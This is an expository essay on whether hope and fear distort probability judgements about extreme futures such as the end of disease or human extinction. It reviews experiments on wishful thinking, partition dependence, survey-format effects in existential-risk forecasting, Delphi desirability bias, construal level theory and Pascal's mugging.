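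When people couldn't tell which way the patch leaned, at least some of them seem to have believed the safe answer rather than just guessing it, as people do when they predict cards. In the first experiment, participants also stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%, and could earn more by stating it honestly. These probabilities were about as biased as the answers. Someone who knew she was only guessing would have said 50%, which favours neither direction.

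Engelmann and colleagues also varied the reward for accuracy, by a factor of up to 200. Higher rewards made people concentrate harder and take longer, but on average did not reduce the bias. In the dot task, though, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. About 40% of them counted more often when the reward was higher, and they became both more accurate and less biased. Because they chose whether to count, they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it makes sense that money would help when it leads people to clearer evidence. Ruth can read more about medicine, but she can't settle what will happen by 2150 the way people in the dot task could settle their question by counting.

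The experiments tell us less about extreme stakes. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade the comfort of a hopeful belief against its costs. It gives the bias as

bias = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where σ is how much a person suffers from dread, q is the chance of harm if the threatening pattern is the true one, Z is how bad the harm would be, M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. If Z doubles, the bias doubles, so a threat as bad as extinction should produce an enormous bias. But when the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, the bias rose by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Reported anxiety had not risen fiftyfold either, only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. So the experiment can't tell us what happens when people are far more afraid.

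The same people tended to show the bias throughout, and some consistently showed the opposite. Those who habitually expect the worst were less prone to wishful thinking. There was some evidence that people with a stronger bias were more likely to believe in an afterlife, but they were no more or less worried about climate change. A person's bias in judging tilted patches is therefore a poor guide to how they think about large, distant threats.

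### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) studied hopes about money using a forecast instead of a visual judgement. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on day 100. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, and "Bakers" earned more if it was low. Both groups saw the same charts and received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than Bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000.

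That figure leaves out 13 students who admitted they had not always reported their best guess. Including them makes it £390. Some of them may have been hedging. A Farmer who predicts a low price will earn the bonus when her wheat sells badly, so a cautious Farmer has a reason to predict too low and a cautious Baker to predict too high. Hedging would therefore hide wishful thinking. Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation, because high prices may have stood out to Farmers just as a team with money riding on it stands out to football fans. But the most obvious difference between the screens should have had the opposite effect, since an arrow drew Farmers' attention to £4,000 and Bakers' to £16,000.

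Mayraz divided the 12 charts by how confident students were about them. The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £635 for the more uncertain charts and £269 for the others. Mayraz (2013), in a later paper also titled *Wishful Thinking*, reanalysed the data with and without four students whose predictions were far from everyone else's. The gap was still larger for the uncertain charts, but the evidence was weaker. A difference that large would arise by chance about four to six times in a hundred. Together with the results from Engelmann and colleagues, this finding supports the view that desire affects judgements more when people are uncertain.

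Mayraz also tested whether the bias grew with the amount at stake. In two of the twelve sessions, students had half as much to gain or lose from the price of wheat. The gap in those sessions was £260, compared with £495 in the others, as one would expect if the bias were proportional to the stake. But only 26 students took part in those two sessions, and the data were also compatible with the stake having no effect.

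Larger bonuses for accuracy didn't reduce the gap, which was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1 and £645 when it was £5. If students had been weighing the pleasure of hope against the money it cost them, as some economists suppose, a bonus five times as large should have cut the bias to a fifth. The students also don't seem to have thought the task hopeless and written down whatever price they wanted, since more confident students were more biased, although that result was statistically weak.

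### What if the stake is a thousand times larger?

Mayraz thinks that desire influences a judgement in the way a piece of evidence would. In his model,

log(biased odds) = log(unbiased odds) + ψ × (value if it happens − value if it doesn't)

where ψ is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a realist. Adding to the logarithm of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds. This is therefore a version of the second possibility raised by the card experiments, in which a stake that raises 50% to 54% raises 1% to only about 1.2%.

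But the stake is in the formula too, and with extreme outcomes it takes over:

| Size of the stake | Odds multiplied by | A 1% chance becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original | 1.17 | 1.2% |
| 10 times as large | 5 | 4.8% |
| 100 times as large | 9 million | over 99.99% |

People who think the end of disease would be a hundred times better than a pay rise aren't practically certain that disease will end. If the formula is roughly right for small sums, either the strength of people's wishes must grow far more slowly than the value they put on an outcome, or the effect of those wishes on probability judgements must level off. An experiment using a few pounds' worth of wheat can't show which explanation is correct.

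The model also gives a precise meaning to the idea that uncertainty leaves room for desire. When someone predicts a quantity such as a price, the bias is proportional to the variance of her beliefs, so it quadruples if her range of plausible prices becomes twice as wide. For a yes-or-no question, a small stake shifts the probability p by about

ψ × (difference in value) × p(1 − p)

which is largest at 50% and close to zero for very small probabilities. On this formula, somebody who gives the end of disease a 1% chance has little room for wishful thinking, because she is nearly sure that it won't happen.

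The formula ignores how well supported a probability is. Suppose Ruth and Nadia both say 1%. Nadia has studied a thousand similar cases, ten of which turned out well, while Ruth has no similar cases to go on and could easily have said 0.1% or 10%. The formula treats them alike, though Ruth seems much easier to sway. Engelmann and colleagues made people uncertain by making two answers hard to tell apart, which brings a probability closer to 50%. The students in Mayraz's experiment were unsure where a price would fall within a range. Neither experiment compared a well-supported small probability with a poorly supported one, as we would need to do for extreme futures.

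### An even spread over the categories

Suppose a colleague asks Ivo whether the "Veltri index" will end the year very high, high, average, low or very low. He has never heard of it, so he might reasonably give each answer 20%. But he would have given "very high" 33% if there had been only three answers. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the probability depends on how the question partitions the possibilities.

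Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question can pull people's probability judgements towards an even split among the possibilities it brings to mind. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, and an even split gives Sunday 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording brings all seven days to mind, and an even split gives Sunday 1/7. Although the two questions mean the same thing, answers leaned towards 1/2 for the first and 1/7 for the second.

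Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people start from an even spread and then adjust it too little for what they know. One simple way to write this is

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

where n is the number of categories, p is the probability the person would give on her knowledge alone, and w is how strongly the even spread pulls on her answer, from 0 to 1. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the pull was weaker for people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis were not immune.

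Suppose a survey asks Ruth to divide 100% among five kinds of long-term future, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". (Surveys of AI researchers have used a question like this.) If she knows nothing and spreads her answer evenly, each extreme gets 20%, and the two together get 40%. If the survey offers only "extremely good", "in between" and "extremely bad", each extreme gets a third, and the two together get two thirds. The next table shows what happens if her knowledge alone would lead her to give "extremely good" 2%.

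| Categories offered | No knowledge (w = 1) | Some knowledge (w = 0.5) | Good knowledge (w = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (extremely good or not) | 50% | 26% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 33% | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 2.8% |

Even when she knows the subject well, she states 6.8% in one survey and 2.8% in another. This gap of four percentage points is as large as the shift that desire produced in the example based on the meta-analysis.

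The probability she gives "extremely bad" would rise in the same way, so anyone who saw only her answers might think that both outcomes seemed more likely to her because they were extreme. Other sets of categories would make respondents look hopeful or fearful. If a survey offers one good future and three bad ones, a respondent who spreads probability evenly gives the bad futures 75% and looks like a pessimist, even if she has no fears. Researchers could test for this by dividing the ordinary middle category into several parts while leaving the extreme ones alone. If respondents then give the extremes less probability, the number of categories has affected their answers, since the extremes are as good and as bad as before.

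Spreading probability evenly across the listed outcomes can be reasonable. Someone with no information needs a starting point, and she may treat the list itself as evidence, assuming that the researcher chose each category because it deserves serious consideration. But the researcher may have listed five futures, from extremely good to extremely bad, only to make a tidy scale. Fox and Clemen also found that people's guesses about the researcher's intentions could not fully explain the tendency towards an even spread.

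### Naming the parts

Describing a category in more detail can also raise its judged probability. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that one group of people put the probability of a random death in the United States being from natural causes at 58% on average. Another group, for whom the same category was split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

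They explained such results with support theory. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of A usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities stand out. In the earlier example, Ruth thought of only one of ten catastrophes that could end humankind. If "extinction" has 1 unit of support for her and "survival" has 99, she gives extinction a probability of 1%. If somebody then names all ten catastrophes and she finds 1 unit of support for each, extinction has 10 units and she gives it 10/109, or about 9%. The true figure was 5%, so her estimate has gone from too low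 to too high.

Whoever writes the list can influence the answer in either direction. A report that lists ten ways humankind could die out and has a single line about survival will probably raise readers' estimates of extinction. A report that lists ten reasons why disease might persist will make the end of disease seem less likely. However, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged a category less likely when the named examples were unusual, so a list of bizarre catastrophes could make extinction seem far-fetched.

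Partition dependence can occur even when people have every possibility in mind. Everyone knows that a week has seven days, but the wording of the question still influenced answers about Sunday. Reminding people of futures they have neglected may therefore correct that omission without removing partition dependence.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

With only two possibilities, spreading probability evenly gives each 50%. People also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, without meaning that the two outcomes are equally likely. In 1999, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that surveys often contain too many answers of 50% because some respondents use the number to mean that they don't know.

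For improbable outcomes, these answers all err in the same direction. Suppose 80 people in a survey give utopia a 2% chance, and 20 people write 50% to say that they don't know. The average is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%

although everyone who expressed a definite view said 2%. The median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, is still 2%. It would be 50% if most of the respondents didn't know. The same 20 people might write 50% for extinction as well, and researchers might then conclude that extreme outcomes seem likely whether they are good or bad. A separate "don't know" option would show how much of the effect came from ignorance.

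### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most dramatic example concerns human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of global catastrophes. Some were experts on such risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median probability of extinction by 2100 as 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

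The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The Institute then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". According to its report on the tournament, the median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

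The median probability given for extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. If extinction is worth −1,000 units, its contribution to expected value shrinks from −50 to about −0.00007. Extinction was just as bad in both surveys, so its value can't explain the change.

The follow-up replaced percentages with odds and also added the examples. People usually see percentages when they read about elections or the weather, and may not think to write 0.0001%. They often see odds with lotteries, and the examples about lightning and the presidency may have suggested very large numbers. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group percentages with the same rare examples and another group odds with only common ones, such as rolling a five with a die.

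Neither answer clearly shows what people really believe. Supporters of the second format could say that its examples helped people understand small probabilities. Critics could reply that people just took their numbers from the examples, since the median answer ended up just beyond the chance of becoming president. Many respondents probably had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was very unlikely. That feeling can be expressed as 5% on a percentage scale or as 1 in 15 million next to a list that includes lightning deaths, so both answers are weak evidence about the actual risk.

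Both answers look strange when translated into rates. At a constant rate, a 5% chance by 2100 would mean one extinction about every 1,500 years, while 1 in 15 million would mean one about every 1.2 billion years. One can defend 5% by arguing that new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, or 1 in 15 million by arguing that killing everybody is extremely hard. But these arguments are about weapons, diseases and machines, and the difference between the two surveys is not evidence for either argument.

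We also can't wait and see which format works better. If humankind survives until 2100, that will favour the lower estimate over the higher one by only about 1.05 to 1. Short-term results don't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, although the experts' median probability of extinction had been six times the superforecasters'.

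The follow-up survey tested members of the public, and the format may matter less to experts. Someone who has already settled on 3% can convert it into 1 in 33 and ignore the lightning comparison. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts because most of them already had views on the subject. The employee also expected a smaller effect among superforecasters because they are more used to working with probabilities. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading one another, which also suggests their views were fairly settled.

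Even a smaller effect could be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000. An expert's estimate may also be settled without being well founded. If she picked up her 5% from earlier surveys that asked for percentages, she would repeat it in any format, along with its original error.

Researchers can still compare hopeful people with fearful ones by asking everyone the same question in the same format, provided the format affects both groups equally. It may not, because people who know less are more easily influenced by the categories and examples they are shown. Suppose enthusiasts for a future technology know less about it than sceptics do, but both groups would give it a 2% chance of success based on their knowledge alone. Faced with a choice between success and failure, enthusiasts with a w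 of 0.5 would say 26%, and sceptics with a w of 0.1 would say 6.8%. The enthusiasts would look like wishful thinkers, even if the difference came entirely from their knowing less.

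## Do people rate distant developments they welcome as more likely?

A Delphi study can put the same question to hopeful and fearful people. Experts anonymously rate a list of possible developments, see a summary of the panel's answers, and can then revise their own. Governments and researchers have used large Delphi studies to anticipate developments in science and technology since the 1960s. According to *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (2022), these studies average about 2,000 participants and can cover as many as 450 developments.

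Delphi studies often ask how welcome a development would be as well as how likely it is. In *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) describe one they ran with 110 experts on European football in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. One statement was that by 2022 investors would own more of Europe's clubs because of the pandemic. Experts judged how probable this was and rated its desirability and its impact on five-point scales. Because these ratings are separate, researchers could use such data to examine whether people overestimate the probability of what they want or of whatever would matter most.

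The data on experts come closer than any other large body of data to showing how informed people judge distant technological change. But researchers can't randomly assign experts their hopes, as Mayraz did with students when he made some Farmers and others Bakers.

### Panels that expect what they want

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies. Experts rated developments they wanted as more likely than those they felt neutral about, and developments they did not want as less likely. The lower ratings for unwanted developments count against the idea that extremity alone raises estimates, since it would have raised those ratings too.

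The gap shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. Seeing the panel's average can correct for experts' wishes only if those wishes differ. Suppose every expert would say 40% without a preference, but hopeful experts say 50% and fearful ones say 30%. With five of each, the average is 40%, and anyone who moves towards it becomes more accurate. With nine hopeful experts and one fearful one, the average is 48%, and the panel will settle on a figure that is too high.

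Ecken and colleagues also proposed a correction for researchers to apply after the survey. As Beiderbeck and colleagues describe it, the correction adjusts the stated probabilities using the experts' own desirability ratings. It requires a separate row of data for each expert's answer to each statement, and they found it so laborious that they recommend simpler methods, such as statistically removing the influence of desirability. A basic adjustment of this kind would be

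adjusted probability = stated probability − b × D

where D is how many steps above neutral the expert rated the development, and b is how many percentage points each step typically adds. If b is 5, an expert who says 50% and rates the development two steps above neutral gets an adjusted figure of 40%.

This adjustment treats the whole difference between enthusiasts and sceptics as bias. If the enthusiasts know something the sceptics don't, subtracting ten points discards good information. The adjustment also relies on panel members differing in how much they want a development. If they all want it equally, their answers can't show how much their wishes have raised their estimates. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer when experts share a strong wish, which is also when the adjustment has the least disagreement to draw on.

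### Working from home in 2030

In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022) give enough detail to show what such a gap looks like. They developed 35 scenarios about remote work with the help of several hundred people. In 2021, 108 people who worked at least partly from home rated how desirable each scenario was, from −3 to 3. They also estimated, as percentages, how far it was already true and how likely it was to be true in 2030. Most of these people were not specialists in forecasting remote work.

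| Scenario | Desirability | Already the case | In 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can always join meetings remotely | 2.04 | 60% | 85% |
| Virtual meetings feel much like live ones | 1.32 | 16% | 62% |
| AI helps to run virtual meetings | 0.91 | 6% | 56% |
| Machines evaluate employees' performance | −2.19 | 12% | 40% |
| Remote workers tend to work too much | −2.54 | 53% | 56% |
| Remote work overloads people | −2.68 | 57% | 50% |
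| Employers monitor screens and webcams | −2.90 | 8% | 27% |

Kauffeld and colleagues report that ratings of desirability and likelihood correlate at 0.33 for the present and 0.43 for 2030. Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings share about 11% and 18% of their variation. Some of this overlap could come from differences in how people use rating scales, since someone who rates everything generously will score high on both.

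The average ratings for each scenario avoid that problem, because largely the same people rated all of them. They also show a sharper contrast between present and future. Participants thought the changes they liked and disliked were equally common in 2021, with an average estimate of 35% for both the 19 scenarios with positive desirability and the 16 with negative desirability. But they expected the changes they liked to spread much further by 2030, to an average of 67%, compared with 47% for those they disliked.

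Many of the welcome scenarios involve new technology, which people might expect to spread whether or not they like it. Comparing only the scenarios that participants rated less than 20% likely for 2021 partly addresses this. The average for the five welcome scenarios rises 43 points, from 15% to 58%, while that for the two unwelcome scenarios rises 24 points, from 10% to 34%. But both unwelcome scenarios involve machines watching or judging employees, and participants may have reasonably expected laws or trade unions to stop them.

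### The optimism of insiders

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) used a German Delphi study from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998 to examine whether experts who work on a technology judge its prospects better than outsiders do. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, 1,127 experts from research, business, government and user groups in the Austrian study assessed the prospects of nearly 300 innovations over the next 15 years.

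Tichy found that the more experts said they knew about a subject, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated their knowledge most highly, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. They were especially hopeful that an innovation would come about and could succeed commercially. Tichy attributes this to the experts' involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it.

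But Tichy was writing in 2002, when the Austrian experts' forecasts still had more than ten years to run, so he could compare experts with one another but could not yet check most of their forecasts against what happened. If insiders are more hopeful than outsiders, the insiders may be too optimistic or the outsiders too pessimistic. One result does favour his view that insiders are too optimistic. Their optimism was stronger for organisational innovations, which depend heavily on whether other people will change how they work, and someone who knows a new system thoroughly doesn't necessarily know whether they will.

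### A large survey without the bias

Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, looked for the same bias in a survey that helped the European Union plan its research programme, Horizon Europe. Participants estimated when each development would happen and selected arguments about it. If wishes distort forecasts, participants should have expected developments sooner when more of them had chosen arguments about how desirable those developments were. Cuhls and colleagues found no consistent relationship of this kind, but the expected dates did correlate with how feasible participants thought the developments were.

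Having to choose arguments may have made participants think harder about obstacles, but the missing bias has other possible explanations. Votes for arguments measure desire only roughly, since people may not bother to argue that ending malaria would be good. The most desirable developments may also be the most difficult. If hope makes people expect the end of malaria five years sooner than an ordinary development, and its difficulty makes them expect it five years later, the two effects will cancel out.

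A date also differs from a probability. An expert could say that fusion power, if it comes, will arrive in 2045, and still think it only 30% likely to come at all. Her hopes might raise the 30% without changing the date. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Ecken and colleagues, but it does show that well-informed people's expectations about the future are not always linked to their desires.

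### Why else would experts expect what they want?

As with voters and their candidates, a correlation between experts' hopes and their expectations doesn't establish a bias. An engineer who has seen a cheap battery work in the laboratory has reason both to think it will reach the market and to want governments to support it.

Experts also choose what to work on. Suppose a third of young physicists put the chance of a new kind of reactor at 10%, a third at 30% and a third at 50%. If those who say 10% go into other fields, the average among those who stay will be 40% instead of 30%. A Delphi panel of those who stay will be more optimistic than physicists in general, and will probably care more about the reactor too, even though wishful thinking didn't affect anyone's estimate. This could explain at least part of what Tichy found, because the people who know most about a subject are usually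 those who chose to stay in it.

Some experts can bring about what they want, like a company director with the budget to buy AI for meetings. Many of the scenarios the remote workers welcomed were changes employers could make to attract staff, while overwork was a problem employers had a reason to fix. So it was partly sensible to expect the good changes to spread further.

The experiments on desire suggest how much of the 20-point gap in the remote-work study might be wishful thinking. For contests and other naturalistic events, Krizan and Windschitl found an average effect on likelihood judgements of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The 2030 estimates had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the same effect would be roughly 5 points, or a quarter of the gap. This estimate is rough because someone might care far more about working from home than about a laboratory contest, and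 because the gap is between liked and disliked scenarios rather than liked and neutral ones.

These figures are also weak evidence about extreme outcomes. Even the least likely of the 35 scenarios got an average probability of 27% for 2030, and none of them would transform human life the way the end of disease would. An expert's hopes may affect her estimate differently when she gives an outcome a 1% chance, and she has usually had less opportunity to see how feasible such an outcome is.

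### Near and far thinking

Distance itself might make people pay more attention to what they want. According to construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope helped to develop, people think about things more abstractly the further away those things seem. Something can seem far away because it is distant in time or space, concerns people unlike oneself, or is unlikely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she will think about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel.

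The economist Robin Hanson popularised a broader version of this idea as a contrast between near and far thinking. LessWrong Wiki's *Near/far thinking* associates near thinking with concrete detail and with what is feasible and safe, and far thinking with abstract goals, desirable but risky acts, strong judgements of good and bad, and confident predictions. The end of disease by 2150 is distant in almost every way, so on Hanson's view people will focus on why it would be wonderful, think too little about drug trials, resistant bacteria and the cost of hospitals, and end up overconfident.

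On its own, Hanson's account predicts that all dramatic distant futures will seem too likely, including unwelcome ones. Killing every human being would be difficult, so people who neglect feasibility might overestimate the probability of extinction too. The account predicts a bias towards good outcomes only if people also fill in missing details with what they want.

Abstract thinking and confidence are also somewhat in tension. *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* notes that construal level theory assumes that feelings of uncertainty help link distance to abstraction, and that nobody had tested this assumption directly. Perhaps people feel unsure about the details of a distant event but confident about its outline. Ruth might have no idea which treatments people will use in 2150 and still feel sure that medicine will have triumphed, even though the triumph depends on the treatments.

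### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Hanson's argument depends on distance producing abstract thinking, and even this step is now in doubt. Calderon and colleagues tested it with 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. They assigned each person to the close or distant version of an experiment on one of the four kinds of distance. Participants then chose between descriptions of everyday actions. For locking a door, they could choose the purpose, "securing the house", or a concrete step, "putting a key in the lock".

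They report their results in *d*, a standardised difference like *g*. They repeated well-known studies for the experiments on time and space, and adapted the same method for the other two.

| Kind of distance | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Other people | – | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
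| Likelihood | – | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, the original effect of time means that a randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than one thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. With the new effect, the figure is 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. For social distance, the result went against the theory, but the abstract and concrete answers also differed in how positive they sounded. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for that difference, the effect disappeared.

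Defenders of the theory dispute this result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that many participants were inattentive or were not reading in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both show an effect of distance in time. These criticisms could explain how Calderon and colleagues missed a modest effect, but they are less convincing as a defence of the original one. For inattention alone to reduce the effect from 0.92 to 0.08, roughly nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the manipulation.

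Other evidence suggests that people may associate the future with abstraction for reasons that have little to do with distance. In *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup, 2023), participants sorted words by pressing keys. They responded faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns and words about the present shared one with concrete nouns. This pattern was largely absent for words about the past. The past can be as distant as the future, so the association may arise because the future hasn't happened yet and people have no details of it to remember.

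None of these experiments tested whether distance changes probability judgements. The theory links distance and likelihood, but in the experiments described in *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?*, researchers varied how likely an event was and measured how abstractly people thought about it. Calderon and colleagues also did not address the indirect effects of distance on people's predictions and decisions, so Hanson could be right that people neglect feasibility in distant futures, even if abstract thinking isn't the reason.

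The rise from 0.33 to 0.43 in the remote-work study is only weak support for him because it compares what people thought about 2021 with what they expected in 2030. Participants had experienced 2021, which limited how far their wishes could affect their answers about it. A better test would ask randomly chosen groups about the same development over different future periods. It would also need to allow for a one-time event having more time to happen by 2100 than by 2030. If a cure has a constant 1% chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving is about 10% within 10 years and 55% within 80, so people should give higher probabilities for the later date even if distance has no effect on their judgement.

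### Hopeful about oneself, gloomy about one's country

*Staying Positive in a Dystopian Future* (Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar, 2018) found that when people listed future events they were excited or worried about, they came up with more good events than bad ones for themselves, but more bad events than good ones for their country. If wishes largely determined expectations, people should be hopeful about their country's future too, since almost everyone would like it to do well.

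People can list an event without judging it likely. Someone might name ten worries about her country, giving each a 5% chance, and three hopes, giving each an 80% chance. She would expect more good events than bad ones, even though she listed more worries than hopes. Pessimism about one's country also does not rule out a desirability bias, because hope may have raised an estimate that is still low.

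The finding fits Garrett and Sharot's experiment, in which people updated optimistically about their own risks but not reliably about the average person's. Delphi experts seem to be an exception, since they are often hopeful about developments that affect whole societies. But a technology may feel much more personal to people whose careers depend on it, and Tichy found the strongest optimism among knowledgeable people in business. Ruth has no such career and learns about the world mostly from the news, so she may judge the chances of ending disease as a worried citizen would, however much she wants it to happen.

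## Is a very large value itself a reason to lower the probability?

Most of the effects described so far would raise Ruth's estimate of how likely a wonderful future is. But she might also lower her estimate because a world without disease sounds too good to be true. This reaction makes sense in some situations, because large rewards often come with small chances.

Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, compared the size of rewards with the chance of getting them in six settings, including roulette and life insurance. In 34,443 bets on British horse races, the horses that would have paid the most won least often. Among bulls whose semen is sold to dairy farmers by catalogue, those whose daughters would earn the farmers the most tended to have lower conception rates (a correlation of −0.39). More influential psychology journals tended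 to accept a smaller share of submissions (−0.26).

Competition explains much of this pattern. Sellers want to charge a lot for a small chance and buyers want to pay little for a large one, which pushes prices towards a fair bet, where the buyer's expected gain equals her expected loss. If she has a chance *p* of winning,

p × (prize − price) = (1 − p) × price

and therefore

p = price / prize

A $2 ticket for a $1,000 prize suggests a chance of 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The true chance is usually a little lower, because the seller takes a cut. In American roulette, a winning $1 bet on a single number returns $36, which suggests a chance of 1 in 36, but the wheel has 38 pockets, so the true chance is 1 in 38.

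Sellers also leave out options that nobody would want, so companies don't list a bull that is poor in both respects. Among all 1,905 Holstein bulls the companies chose from, the correlation was only −0.13.

Pleskac and Hertwig tested whether people infer chances from rewards. They let 138 students earn $2 and then offered them a gamble that cost $2. The prize was $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, depending on the group. The students knew the price and the prize, but had to guess how many of the 100 marbles in a basket would win. A fair bet would have 80, 50, 20 or 10 winning marbles, respectively. The students guessed lower numbers for larger prizes, whereas wishful thinkers would have guessed higher ones.

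In most of the card experiments, people knew the odds, so they could infer nothing more about them from the prize. These students had little information about the odds other than the prize. When people don't know the odds, a larger prize may strengthen their hopes but also make them infer a smaller chance. These effects could cancel out, so an experiment that measured only the total effect could miss both.

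### Learning what a large reward means

*Exploiting risk–reward structures in decision making under uncertainty* (Leuker, Pachur and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people learn this link from experience. In the first of three experiments, 62 adults made many choices between gambles. Larger prizes had smaller chances for one group, while prizes and chances were unrelated overall for the other. The researchers didn't tell either group about the pattern.

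Everyone then chose between a certain sum and an unknown chance of winning twice as much. The first group became less willing to gamble as the prizes grew, while the size of the prize made little difference to the second group. Yet both groups estimated that larger prizes were less likely. The second group may have brought this expectation from everyday life or learned it during the experiment, because the researchers had left out pairs in which one gamble had both the larger prize and the better chance of winning, so the larger prize in each pair always had the smaller chance.

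The second experiment removed that problem by having 90 people price one gamble at a time. It also included a group for whom larger prizes were more likely. These people learned the unusual pattern and became more willing to gamble as the prizes grew. In the third experiment, people learned from bets on the temperature in Berlin without being told the chances. People's distrust of large rewards therefore seems to depend partly on what they have learned about where those rewards come from.

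### Futures that nobody sells

Ruth can't buy a ticket for the end of disease, so she can't estimate its probability by dividing a ticket price by its value. Leuker and colleagues expect no link between risk and reward even in newly forming markets, because competition has not yet had time to create one. No similar process has removed the possible futures of humankind that are both unlikely and undesirable.

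The rule makes more sense for proposals. If a charity tells Ruth that £10 will very probably save a thousand lives, she can ask why other donors haven't already funded it. They may have overlooked it, but they may also have found a mistake in the figures. The size of the promised benefit is then evidence against the claim.

A valuable goal that remains unmet may also be hard to reach because people have already tried. They have wanted to end disease for thousands of years and have presumably dealt with many of the easier cases, so what remains is probably hard. These failed attempts are a good reason to lower the probability, and Ruth can take them into account without deciding how good success would be. If she has already studied the record of medicine and then lowers her estimate again because success would be so valuable, she counts the same difficulty twice. The argument is much weaker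 for extinction, since hardly anyone has tried to bring it about.

### Pascal's mugging

If Ruth multiplies probabilities by values, she may seem to need to lower the probability of claims about very large values. Suppose a stranger asks her for £5 and promises to use magical powers to save 10³⁰ lives in return. She thinks there is only one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. If she pays, the expected number of lives saved is still 10¹⁰, or ten billion. If she lowers the probability to one in 10⁴⁰, he can just as easily promise to save 10⁶⁰ lives.

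Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Almost everyone agrees that Ruth should keep her £5, but if she accepts both the probability and the value, it is hard to explain why.

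One answer is that her probability should have depended on the number from the start. A liar can promise 10⁶⁰ lives as easily as 10³⁰, and may prefer the larger number because it is more persuasive. So the promise gives her no reason to keep her probability fixed as the number rises. But she still doesn't know how quickly it should fall, and if it fell more slowly than the number rose, the stranger could still persuade her by promising more lives.

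Robin Hanson proposed a definite rate, which Yudkowsky discussed at length and called a leverage penalty. Suppose the fate of N people depends on one person's decision. Of all the people in that situation, only one makes the decision and N are at the receiving end. Before looking at any other evidence, Ruth should therefore give herself a chance of only about 1/N of being the one who decides. The expected number of lives she could save is then at most about

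N × (1/N) = 1

however large a number the stranger names.

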